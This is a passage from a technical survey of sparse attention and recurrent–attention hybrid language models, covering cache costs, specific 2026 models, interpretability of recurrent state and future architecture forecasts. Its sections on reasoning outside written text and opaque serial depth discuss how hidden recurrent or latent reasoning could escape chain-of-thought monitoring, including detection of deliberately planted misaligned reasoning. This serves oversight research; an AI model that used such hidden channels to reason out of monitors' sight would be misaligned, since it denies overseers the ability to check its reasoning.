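$$I_{t,s}=\sum_{h} w_{t,h}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_{t,h}^{\top}k_s\big)$$

Here q_t,h is the indexer query of head h, w_t,h is a weight that the layer computes from the current token, and k_s is the indexer key, which all heads share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) uses a version of this formula that scores blocks of tokens instead of individual tokens.

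Suppose the indexer has two heads with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the layer can select two of three earlier tokens. The first token's match values for the two heads' queries are 3 and −1, the second's are 1 and 2, and the third's are −2 and 4. Negative values count as zero, so the tokens' scores are 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the layer selects the first two. The layer uses these scores only to select tokens, and it computes the selected tokens' attention weights from their ordinary keys.

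The selection itself provides no gradient from which the indexer could learn, so DeepSeek trained it to imitate the weights of full attention.

A sparse attention layer selects earlier tokens anew for each token. If it passes over a name now, it can still select that name 10,000 tokens later, when a question makes it relevant. A recurrent layer must keep or discard information before the question appears. Sparse attention can also miss information, but only if the indexer scores it too low or the answer depends on more tokens than the layer can select.

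### What sparse attention saves

DSA saves computation and memory traffic but not storage. Chen Zhang (2026) explains in *The Sparse Attention Landscape* that the server has to keep every cache entry because any token might be selected later. The indexer keys add a little more to the cache.

The worked example from the beginning shows how this differs from the savings of a recurrent layer. The model has 48 layers, and each attention layer caches 4,096 bytes per token. Suppose an indexer key adds 128 bytes and the layer selects 2,048 tokens. At a million tokens, the four possible designs compare as follows.

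| Design | Stored | Read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in 48 layers | 197 GB | 197 GB |
| Sparse attention in 48 layers | 203 GB | 6.5 GB |
| Recurrent in 36, full attention in 12 | 49 GB | 49 GB |
| Recurrent in 36, sparse attention in 12 | 51 GB | 1.7 GB |

Sparse attention cuts the amount read by a factor of 30 and slightly increases the amount stored. Recurrent layers cut both by a factor of four. A model that combines the two methods therefore stores about a quarter as much as the transformer and reads less than 1 percent as much.

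Most of the remaining 1.7 GB is indexer keys. The layer has to read all of them for every new token, so this part still grows with the text. The indexer's work also grows during prefill. For a million-token prompt, each head of ordinary attention makes about 500 billion comparisons and each sparse head makes about 2 billion, but each indexer head still makes 500 billion. The indexer's comparisons take less compute because the vectors are short, but the total work still grows with the square of the length.

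MiniMax chose this route for M3. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Skyler Miao, the company's head of research and development, published a diagram giving speedups of 9.7 times for prefill and 15.6 times for decoding at a million tokens. The speedups should be smaller at around 100,000 tokens, a typical length for coding agents, because the full-attention cache is only a tenth as large. According to Chen Zhang, M3 selects tokens without compressing them, so it does not shrink the cache.

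MiniMax's change from lightning to sparse attention fits its earlier objections. A sparse layer has an ordinary cache with a separate entry for each token, so a server can reuse any shared beginning of a prompt and delete the entries for rejected guesses. The layer has no recurrent state where rounding errors could build up. The company's worry about undetected losses also applies to sparse attention, but the exact text remains available to the model.

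### Compressing the cache as well

DeepSeek's V4 also reduces storage without using recurrent layers. Chen Zhang describes how it alternates between two kinds of attention. The first, compressed sparse attention, merges every four tokens into one entry and uses an indexer to select among the entries. The second, heavily compressed attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. At a million tokens, a layer of the first kind selects from 250,000 entries, while a layer of the second kind reads about 7,800. The model's first two layers use sliding windows.

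If the other layers are split evenly between the two kinds, they store on average 13 percent as many entries as they would with one entry per token. This explains most of the reported saving at a million tokens, where V4-Pro's cache is only 10 percent the size of V3.2's.

A merged entry loses detail, as a recurrent state does, but it doesn't lose more as the text grows. An entry in V4 always represents four or 128 tokens, whereas a recurrent state stays the same size whether it represents 10,000 tokens or a million. However, V4's cache keeps growing with the text.

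Reusing the start of a prompt is also easier than with a recurrent layer. A server can reuse merged entries up to the last complete group, so it has to reprocess at most 127 tokens to rebuild an unfinished group. DeepSeek handles the sliding-window entries separately and can store them in full, save them at intervals or recompute them, depending on whether storage or computation is scarcer.

*Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compares this kind of compression directly with a recurrent layer. Its design adds a learned summary token after every eight tokens of text. Later tokens attend to nearby text in full but to distant text only through the summaries. The hybrids use three of these layers for each full-attention layer. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, they outperformed hybrids with Gated DeltaNet by 3.69 percent when trained from scratch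 and by 5.48 percent when converted from an existing model. The advantage is plausible, because the summary layers had a much larger memory at that length. However, Kuaishou was testing its own design, and the result does little to show which method is most accurate for a given amount of memory.

### Models with recurrent and sparse layers

A hybrid's few full-attention layers use the most computing resources on long texts, so replacing them with sparse attention is the obvious next step. Several developers did so in 2026. MiniCPM-SALA mixes linear and sparse attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses sparse attention where the company's earlier hybrids used full attention.

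Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* reports that 34 of its 45 layers use KDA and the other 11 combine MLA with DSA. A community conversion of the released files, *GLM-5.3-Flash-GGUF*, lists the same numbers. Raschka calls the model a "super hybrid" because both kinds of layer are designed to be efficient.

Z.ai reports in *GLM-5.3-Flash* that the model needs 3.0 times less attention compute and a 4.4 times smaller cache than GLM-5.3, averaged per layer. Keeping a cache in only 11 of 45 layers shrinks the average cache per layer by a factor of 4.1, so the recurrent layers account for most of the memory saving. The compute saving is smaller, probably because the earlier GLM-5 models already used sparse attention. Replacing a sparse attention layer with a KDA layer saves less compute than replacing a full attention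 layer, but just as much memory.

The model also reduces the indexer's overhead with IndexPool, which merges the indexer keys of four tokens into one by weighted averaging. In the worked example, this would cut the amount read for each new token from 1.7 GB to about 0.5 GB. By Z.ai's own calculation, the cache per layer is still slightly larger than in Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Only months earlier, Z.ai had chosen sparse attention over Gated DeltaNet for GLM-5. Memory is a likely reason for the change. The company served GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese AI chips, whose main limits are memory capacity and bandwidth, especially with contexts of up to a million tokens. It used ReplaySSM, the method described earlier, to write the recurrent states less often. GLM-5.3-Flash scores much higher than GLM-5.2 on programming tests, for example 63.4 compared with 46.2 on DeepSWE. But it was trained on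 a new collection of 30 trillion tokens and differs in other parts of its design, so the scores don't isolate KDA's effect.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot made the same change to K3, a finished model. Raschka reports that the released model cards list 69 KDA layers in both K3 and K3.1 Pro, but that K3's other 24 layers are gated MLA and K3.1 Pro's are gated DSA. In K3.1 Pro's configuration file, each sparse layer can select up to 2,048 positions per query. Moonshot made the change to reduce the cost of long contexts, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

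The change reduces how much of the cache the model reads for each token, but not the memory the cache needs. If the entries are the same size as in K3, a million tokens still take about 27 GB on each GPU in the setup LMSYS described, plus memory for the indexer keys.

Moonshot did not repeat K3's pretraining, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), so it must have introduced the sparse layers into a model that had learned to use full attention. MiniMax had failed at something similar with sliding windows. A likely reason for the different outcome is that DSA can still reach every token. A head that has learned to retrieve a name from 200,000 tokens back can still do so if the indexer finds the name, whereas a sliding window puts the name out of the head's reach. K3's KDA layers, which Moonshot left unchanged, also carry information between distant parts of the text.

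The API price fell by about a third. Sparse attention may have contributed, but prices also depend on competition, and MiniMax and DeepSeek had both released much cheaper models in the week before.

### What the replacement costs in accuracy

K3.1 Pro's scores show no sign that the sparse layers hurt performance. It scored 92.1 on BrowseComp, compared with 91.2 for K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports an increase from 55.95 to 61.2 percent on an internal test of long programming tasks. However, K3.1 Pro also received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of subject areas. That training could have offset a loss from the switch to sparse layers, so the higher scores do not rule one out.

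The Kuaishou team measured the effect more directly by replacing the full-attention layers in its hybrids with 1.9 and 4 billion parameters with layers that select blocks of the original text. The other three quarters of the layers used summary tokens, so the results may not carry over exactly to hybrids with KDA. After further training, the models retrieved single items about as well as before and kept most of their general abilities, but they got worse at tasks that draw on the whole text, such as finding its most frequent words.

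Another experiment by the team helps explain the difference. At 128,000 tokens, an ideal selection of about 4 percent of the text captured about 82 percent of the attention weight, and retrieval was almost as good as with full attention. The other 18 percent of the weight was spread thinly over the rest of the text. It is hardly needed to answer a question about one sentence, but it is needed to count words, because every occurrence contributes a little to the answer.

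Each sparse layer in K3.1 Pro reads at most 2,048 tokens, or 0.2 percent of a million-token text. The model's KDA layers process every token and might make up for some of the loss on tasks such as counting or comparing items spread across a very long document. Testing K3 and K3.1 Pro on such tasks, ideally after both had received the same additional training, would be more informative than a retrieval test, which would not show whether the KDA layers compensate.

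## Interpreting and monitoring models with recurrent state

In an attention layer, each head gives every earlier token a weight, so a researcher can see, for example, that a head retrieved an amount from an invoice 10,000 tokens back. A recurrent layer instead adds all earlier tokens into one matrix, and *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* notes that this matrix cannot be expanded back into tokens. In a 3:1 hybrid, three quarters of the layers have this limitation.

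### Attention weights for a layer without attention

Researchers can still calculate how much each earlier token contributed to a recurrent layer's output. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, did this by unrolling Mamba's recurrence. In each channel, the weight of the input at position j in the output at position i is

$$\tilde\alpha_{i,j}=C_i\,(\bar A_i\,\bar A_{i-1}\cdots\bar A_{j+1})\,\bar B_j$$

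As in the attention form of Mamba-2, the weight combines how strongly token j entered the state (B̄_j), how much of it remains (the product in brackets) and how strongly token i reads it (C_i).

The same approach works for the delta rule. In the earlier example, a layer wrote 5 and then 9 under the key (1, 0), and then 2 under (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the query (1, 0) returned 6.96, which equals 0 × 5 + 0.64 × 9 + 0.6 × 2. The 5 has a weight of zero, even though its key matches the query exactly, because the second write removed it. Unlike softmax weights, these weights need not add up to one, and they can be negative, as when the query (0, 1) gives the 9 a weight of −0.48.

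Mamba also produces far more of these weights than anyone can inspect. It has a separate table of weights for every entry of every channel's state. Ali and colleagues estimate that a Mamba layer has about 100N times as many tables as a transformer layer, where N is the number of state entries per channel. When N is 16, that is about 1,600 times as many, so they average over the channels. Mamba-2 needs only one table per head.

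The formula leaves out two parts of a Mamba block. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, so a large weight on one token may partly reflect its neighbors. A gate then scales the output and can suppress it, so a large weight may have little effect. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024) includes most of what the formula omits and extends the method to other recurrent designs, such as RWKV. This version gave better explanations than the narrower formula.

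Ali and colleagues tested their weights mainly on image classifiers. When they used the raw weights to separate an object from its background, they labeled 67.6 percent of pixels correctly for Mamba and 59.7 percent for a transformer. With a more elaborate method that also uses gradients, they labeled 74.7 percent correctly for Mamba and 79.3 percent for the transformer. The hidden weights are therefore about as useful as real attention weights for separating objects from backgrounds, though Ali and colleagues warn that such scores do not show which model is easier to explain.

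### Steering, probing and editing

Several other methods transfer to recurrent models with little change, because they work on the vectors passed from layer to layer, which these models also have. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of them on Mamba and RWKV models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The first, activation steering, changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The vector is the average activation over examples that show the behavior minus the average over examples that don't. Steering worked on the recurrent models, but its effects were often smaller than on transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behavior was 0.15 for Mamba and 0.2 for a transformer of similar size.

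Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. They took the difference between RWKV's states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state just before the model answered. The model then answered in French with a story about dogs. They needed only one change because the state carried it forward, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector at every token.

The second method, the tuned lens, predicts the next token from a model's intermediate vectors. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

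The third technique, probing, uses a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then used them to identify the correct answers to hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one of the simplest probes scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on the transformer. A detector for unusual activations, meant to recognize the Bob questions, scored 0.82 on Mamba and 0.85 on the transformer.

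Fact-editing methods developed for transformers also work on Mamba, a state-space model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that when Mamba recalls a fact, the middle layers matter most at the last token of the fact's subject and later layers matter most at the end of the prompt, as in transformers. A small change to one weight matrix was enough to insert a new fact.

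### Tracing a lookup through a hybrid

The studies above used models without attention layers. In 2026, three groups examined how recurrent and attention layers work together in hybrids, and all three found that the recurrent layers do more than supply background for attention.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the answer first emerges at one attention layer, and the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine what that layer looks for. When Zeng and colleagues replaced these three layers' output at the last token with their output from a prompt about a different key, the model gave the other key's value in 99 percent of cases.

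Removing the same output cut the attention layer's weight on the correct entry from 83 to 6 percent, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later attention layers found the answer. An ablation study that measured only accuracy, as many do, would have missed what the recurrent layers do. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks this backup, removal cut accuracy to 13 percent. Larger models spread the work over several groups of recurrent layers, which makes it harder to trace.

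The mechanism seems similar in different hybrids. Zeng and colleagues replaced the corresponding Mamba-2 layers in IBM's Granite 4.0 with Gated DeltaNet layers from Qwen3.5, and retrieval accuracy recovered to 92–94 percent without any change to either model's weights.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model asked where the ball is must first look up who has it, then where she is. In the four hybrids they examined most closely, recurrent layers carried the intermediate result, Alice, to an attention layer, which used it to find the garden. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 percent of the second lookup on one task, although only four of the 28 layers that mix tokens use attention.

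After that layer, a probe could still read the intermediate result, even though the result no longer affected the answer as it had earlier. A successful probe therefore shows that information is present, but not that the model is still using it.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of memory separately. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state before asking a question. With the cache alone, the models retained 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at retrieving exact items, while with the state alone they retrieved nothing. But the state alone preserved 70 to 80 percent of their ability to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language, compared with about 1 percent for the cache alone.

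When instructed to "Answer only in French", a model with only the attention cache could name the required language but still answered in English. Researchers who looked only at attention would find the instruction but might miss what makes the model follow it. This could matter for safety, because the recurrent state also carried more of an assigned persona than the cache did.

The state alone also produced false memories. After reading a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", the models often reported that "sleep" was on it. The state apparently preserved the general topic but not the exact words.

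Discarding one memory puts a model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could explain part of these results. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer's content came from the first text and its language from the second.

Kale and colleagues' results suggest that the recurrent state is of some use for retrieval. In four of seven hybrids, changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the new fact as the answer by 1.3 to 2.7. An effect of this size can influence an answer without being enough to produce it alone. All three studies used short, artificial tasks, so it is unclear how well these divisions of labor hold in long agent sessions.

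### Reasoning outside the written text

Developers can monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out, for signs of deception or other misconduct, but only if the model does its important reasoning there. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes an argument by Korbak and colleagues that transformers have to write down long reasoning. Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A result from the last layer can return to the first only as a written token, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can perform has to pass through the text.

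A recurrent layer adds a path that bypasses the text, but the path leads only to the same layer at the next token. The state of layer 5, for example, goes to layer 5 and never back to layer 1. COCONUT, a design from Meta, by contrast feeds the model's final hidden vector back into the first layer as the next input, in place of a written token. After 1,000 such steps, the model has made 1,000 complete passes through its layers without writing a readable word. Looped transformers are an intermediate case because they repeat some or all of their layers a set number of times before each token.

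A recurrent layer updates its state a million times over a million-token text, but these updates are not equivalent to a million steps of reasoning. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet compute each token's decay, key, value and write strength from the output of the layer below, independently of the state. The new state is therefore a linear function of the old one, so a parallel scan like Mamba's can combine a million updates in 20 rounds.

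Older recurrent networks work differently. A typical update is

$$h_t=\tanh(W h_{t-1}+U x_t)$$

where the non-linear function tanh applies to the old state at every token. There is no known general way to combine a long series of such updates into a few rounds. In a linear recurrence, by contrast, the state cannot affect which operation comes next. If a running total passes ten, the layer cannot switch to a different rule in response, although a higher layer that reads the total can. The number of such reactions is limited by the number of layers, unless the model writes something down.

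### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use opaque serial depth to measure how long a model's unwritten reasoning can be. This depth is the longest chain of simple operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens, when the computation runs as much in parallel as possible. For example, adding n numbers in pairs has a depth of about log₂ n. The researchers calculated upper limits of 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B.

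Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapted the measure at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. With a more permissive definition of a simple operation and more shortcuts, they obtained 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, so depths are comparable only when researchers calculate them in the same way. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, their approximation is

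$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

A transformer with 48 layers and vectors of width 2,048 has a depth of 3,408 at 1,000 tokens and 3,888 at a million, an increase of only 14 percent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a limit for recurrent layers that grows in proportion to the text's length, while Sheffield and colleagues describe the increase for Mamba and DeltaNet as moderate. The results differ because the first limit covers recurrent layers in general, including non-linear ones, and follows the state from token to token, while the second uses the linear updates in Mamba and DeltaNet. A computer could process these updates in parallel even if the model normally runs them one at a time.

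| Design | What it passes on without writing text | Effect on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Keys and values, to higher layers | Grows slowly with text length |
| Mamba | State, within the same layer | Moderate increase |
| DeltaNet and KDA | State, within the same layer | Moderate increase, larger than Mamba's |
| Looped transformer | Output of the repeated layers | Multiplied by the number of loops |
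| COCONUT | Final vector, back to the first layer | Multiplied by the number of hidden steps |

Delta-rule layers add more depth than Mamba because combining two of their updates means multiplying two matrices. For states of 128 by 128 numbers, each multiplication takes about eight levels. Combining a million updates in pairs takes about twenty rounds, or 160 levels per layer, compared with 20 levels for summing a million terms in attention. If 36 layers of the 48-layer transformer used the delta rule, its depth at a million tokens would rise from 3,888 to roughly 9,000. This is an upper estimate, since a better method of combining the updates could lower it. A COCONUT-style version of the original transformer would reach a depth of almost four million after 1,000 hidden steps.

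Sheffield and colleagues found that Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers. They call this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, but probably less concerning than the same depth from additional layers. They estimate that every open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth of 17,000 or less.

Depth alone can be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 12,200 levels of depth come from repeatedly normalizing small tables of 16 numbers, which cannot support any dangerous reasoning. KDA's updates are harder to dismiss because they involve large states and learned parameters.

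State tracking could make hybrids harder to monitor. A delta-rule layer with negative eigenvalues, which Olmo Hybrid has but Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear lack, can track a long series of swaps in its state, whereas a transformer might have to write down the positions along the way. According to its title, *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrids can manage with less written working, which would leave a monitor with less to read.

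In this case, the text omits bookkeeping, in which the input determines each operation in advance. Planning to deceive someone probably requires choosing each step based on the previous result, which linear updates do not allow within a layer. This limit does not guarantee that such planning will appear in the text, because a model can combine recurrent layers with attention and feed-forward networks.

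A recurrent state could become a more serious obstacle to monitoring if a system used it as long-term memory in place of text. Both groups warn that a model that repeatedly reads and rewrites unreadable memories can build up reasoning over many sessions. Saving a state to avoid processing the same prompt twice, or passing a translated state to another model, does not have this effect as long as the operator also keeps the text.

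### No direct test of hybrids

No published study appears to have tested whether current hybrids are harder or easier to monitor through their chain of thought than comparable transformers. The closest studies concern other designs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that repeat their layers, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares written reasoning with reasoning in hidden vectors. The second also cites work by Ramjee, who used probes to detect misaligned reasoning in a COCONUT-style model even when its answers looked harmless. Hidden reasoning can therefore sometimes be detected, although that model's flaw was planted deliberately.

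Evidence from closed models doesn't settle the question either. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, for unclear reasons. OpenAI's chief scientist says that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Some reports suggest a looped design, but there is no public confirmation, and no evidence connects the drop in monitorability to the kind of recurrent layers used in hybrids.

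Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 would be good candidates for a direct test because they are similar in size and training, and anyone can download them. Researchers could give both models questions with a hint to the answer and check how often the written reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the hint changes the answer. Both models would first need the same reasoning training, since differences at that stage could affect what they write as much as the architecture does.

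## Competing expectations about future architectures

Researchers disagree about whether future language models will rely mainly on attention or recurrence, and some expect a different design to replace both. Few of their forecasts include a date or a measurable outcome. The main exception is a public bet on whether transformer-like models will still lead most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027.

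### Mostly recurrence, with some attention

Albert Gu, who developed S4 and Mamba with colleagues, argued for recurrence in *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers*, a 2025 essay from Goomba Lab. The essay compares a transformer to a database, which stores every item separately, and a state-space model to a brain, which has a limited memory and updates it constantly. Gu writes that dozens of groups have found that the best mix is between roughly 3:1 and 10:1, even without considering computational efficiency. The studies described earlier only partly support this range. In the experiments by Bae and colleagues, a 1:1 mix predicted text best, and Moonshot found 1:1 and 3:1 practically equal. Gu also judges models by perplexity, which barely reflects the loss of recall at higher ratios.

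Gu also makes a more unusual argument about tokens. Gu believes attention works well only if each stored item is meaningful by itself, which is true of most words but not of single letters. Gu's group trained models on text one character at a time, with 8,192 characters of context, and Mamba predicted the text better than a transformer that used twice as much computation. Gu expects the two to be about equal on ordinary tokens, or the transformer to be slightly ahead. On this view, recurrent layers should become more valuable if developers stop dividing text into tokens. Gu raised the subject again in a Stanford talk in April 2026, according to the abstract in *Pre-Read* (2026). Today's large hybrids all use tokens, so their results do not test the argument.

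Gu also proposes a test for future designs. Suppose someone doubles the length of a text by inserting a meaningless filler token after every real one. An ideal model would use hardly any more memory or computation. A transformer's cache doubles and its attention computation quadruples. A recurrent layer's state stays the same size, but the layer still processes twice as many tokens. A 3:1 hybrid also fails, because its attention layers store all the filler.

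Nathan Lambert, who worked on the later training of Olmo Hybrid, is also optimistic about hybrids. In the scaling experiments behind that model, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a 3:1 hybrid with Gated DeltaNet did best, followed by Gated DeltaNet alone, the transformer, a hybrid with Mamba-2, and Mamba-2 alone. The gaps persisted as the models grew. But the transformer beat the Mamba-2 hybrid in these experiments, whereas Mamba-2 hybrids beat transformers in those by NVIDIA and by Bae and colleagues. The case for recurrence therefore depends on the choice of layer and on training details that differ between groups.

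Chen and colleagues predict that the field will converge on models with both a compressed state and an exact record of the text. They call this a conjecture and say their survey of 140 models is consistent with it but doesn't demonstrate it, since serving costs alone could explain the trend. They also point out that the exact record doesn't have to be inside the model. An agent that can search its own files already has one, which might let developers keep even fewer attention layers.

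### Cheaper attention

DeepSeek and MiniMax have instead kept attention in every layer and reduced the computation it requires. MiniMax's M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token with a context of a million tokens, according to company figures in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (Li, 2026). Gu doubts that sparse attention is a lasting solution, because it still stores every token separately and may depend even more on individual tokens being meaningful. Gu offers this as a hypothesis, without an experiment to support it.

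The two camps have moved closer together. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro all combine recurrent layers with sparse attention, so their success would support both expectations. It would be clearer evidence if DeepSeek or MiniMax added recurrent layers to a future flagship model, or if Moonshot or Alibaba removed them.

### Choosing a mechanism, or replacing both

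A third possibility is that models will choose between attention and recurrence as they run. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) describes a trend in this direction, in which developers first used routing to select experts and have since extended it to attention blocks and the connections between layers. Google's experimental Oryx can switch between attention and recurrence, but it cannot yet decide by itself when to do so. Choosing a hybrid for each task looks closer to practical use, because a developer can convert one trained transformer into several hybrids and test each on its intended task.

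Others expect a new architecture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects one to bring as large a gain as transformers brought over LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, left Google to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) presents the move as part of a search for the transformer's successor. Google had spent about $2.7 billion in 2024 on a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of the Character.AI team, so the companies evidently value this expertise. But the appointment doesn't show what OpenAI plans to build, and Shazeer could just as well work on improving attention.

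Huxiu also cites a Google DeepMind paper's argument that transformers are poor at maintaining an internal state that keeps changing. This weakness is real, but some hybrids address it, so it is not by itself a reason to expect both mechanisms to disappear. The startup Pathway wants to go further. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, talks to Lorica (2026) about models that reason in hidden vectors and learn from experience. This expectation will not have much support until such a model competes with the best transformers and hybrids at a similar cost.

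### Agents, chips and software

Full attention requires more computation in long agent sessions, which helps explain why MiniMax moved away from it again so soon after M2. Sparse attention and recurrent layers both reduce this computation, but recurrent layers have an advantage mainly when memory capacity is the limit, because sparse attention still stores the whole text. Developers can also shorten an agent's history instead of changing the model, as Moonshot did for K3 on BrowseComp, so long sessions do not always require long contexts.

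Tri Dao, who developed Mamba with Gu, divides an architecture's value into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{capability}}{\text{dollar}}=\frac{\text{computation}}{\text{dollar}}\times\frac{\text{capability}}{\text{computation}}$$

In Moonshot's experiments, a transformer needed 1.16 times as much training computation as a KDA hybrid to perform equally well. That advantage would disappear if the hybrid used its chips only 86 percent as efficiently, since 1.16 × 0.86 is about 1. The hybrid could still be cheaper to run on long texts. Dao said in Imbue's *Tri Dao, Stanford* (2024) that there are probably many paths to a good language model, provided the architecture is reasonable and suits the hardware.

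Olmo Hybrid shows how software can cancel such a gain. To keep its results numerically stable, Lambert's team had to turn off two optimizations in vLLM and store the recurrent states in 32-bit precision. This slowed generation so much that reinforcement learning took more compute than for the matching transformer, even though that transformer doesn't share keys and values between heads. Lambert expected the tools to need another three to six months. By the time Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, vLLM and SGLang both had fast software for its KDA layers. This suggests the problem is temporary for designs that large companies support, though an unusual new layer would face the same delay.

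Barber is less optimistic about software in general. Llama was a simple stack of identical layers, but current models mix so many kinds of attention, routing and communication that they resemble the complicated recommendation systems Barber saw at Meta. AI agents could write fast code for each new design, but they need a reliable reference version to check it against, because faulty code can produce output that looks correct. This happened with SGLang's early K3 code, in which the recurrent state slowly drifted.

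Hardware adds a longer-lasting obstacle. In an interview with Potts (*Podcast episode*, 2022), Cornell Tech professor Sasha Rush described a loop in which chip designers build for transformers because they work well, which makes transformers cheaper and alternatives harder to explore. Even Extropic, a startup whose chips compute with random fluctuations, is adapting transformer-like models to its hardware. Extropic expects its chips to lead eventually to new kinds of model, but in the near term it plans to run them alongside existing processors built for matrix multiplication (*Z1T*, 2026).

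This loop has held back recurrent layers less than one might expect, because Mamba-2 and KDA express them as matrix multiplications. It is a greater obstacle for recurrent networks with non-linear updates, which must process text one step at a time. Hardware therefore suits attention and linear recurrence better than many of the designs that might replace both.

### The cost of being wrong

Rush also argued that companies plan very large training runs years ahead and avoid major changes. MiniMax made such a change with its first hybrid, a decision that would tie up more than 80 percent of its research and development resources. Zhong Yiran, who led the architecture design, later recalled being almost 99 percent sure of success but estimated that the company's founder, Yan Junjie, thought the chance was closer to half, according to Li. The team ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before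 the final run but missed the weakness in multi-step reasoning that later led the company back to full attention.

Converting a trained transformer is a much cheaper way to try a new architecture than training a model from scratch. Zancato (2026), in *Can we change an AI model’s architecture without retraining it from scratch?*, reports that Amazon's Priming method costs less than 1 percent of the original training and can double throughput. Moonshot also added sparse attention to K3.1 Pro without repeating K3's pretraining.

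Being able to convert a trained model with little compute weakens the argument that companies are locked into their current architecture. It does much less to address hidden losses like MiniMax's, because developers still have to find out what the converted model does worse. The risk of such losses is a reason for caution about any change, including a move to sparse attention, and doesn't favor any one alternative.

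### What the closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published layer-by-layer designs of their current frontier models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* listed 102 models in September 2026. It included OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4, whose weights are public, but no Claude, Gemini or closed GPT models. GPT-OSS has no recurrent layers, but OpenAI may build its closed models differently. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but depth doesn't show what kinds of layer a model contains.

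Lambert puts the chance that one of the three companies' frontier models uses recurrent layers at "around a coin flip", and calls this a total guess. If each company decided independently, an even chance of at least one hybrid would mean about a 21 percent chance for each. But the companies face similar costs and read the same research, so their decisions are probably related. Lambert thinks the savings from recurrent layers would be hard to ignore if they hold at frontier scale, but says the companies may already have something better.

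Prices are weak evidence about architecture because they also depend on profit margins. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* gives a margin of 85 percent in its headline. If that is the margin on serving models, serving costs Anthropic 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A new architecture that halved this cost would save 7.5 cents, which Anthropic could keep without changing its prices.

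Speed is also weak evidence of whether a model has recurrent layers. In SGLang, software improvements and speculative decoding together made K3 almost ten times as fast for a single user without changing the trained model. Measuring how much a model slows down as its context grows would be more informative, since a hybrid should slow down less than a transformer with full attention. But sparse attention and compressed caches also reduce this slowdown, so even a careful measurement from outside could not identify recurrent layers with confidence.

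### The Rush-Frankle wager

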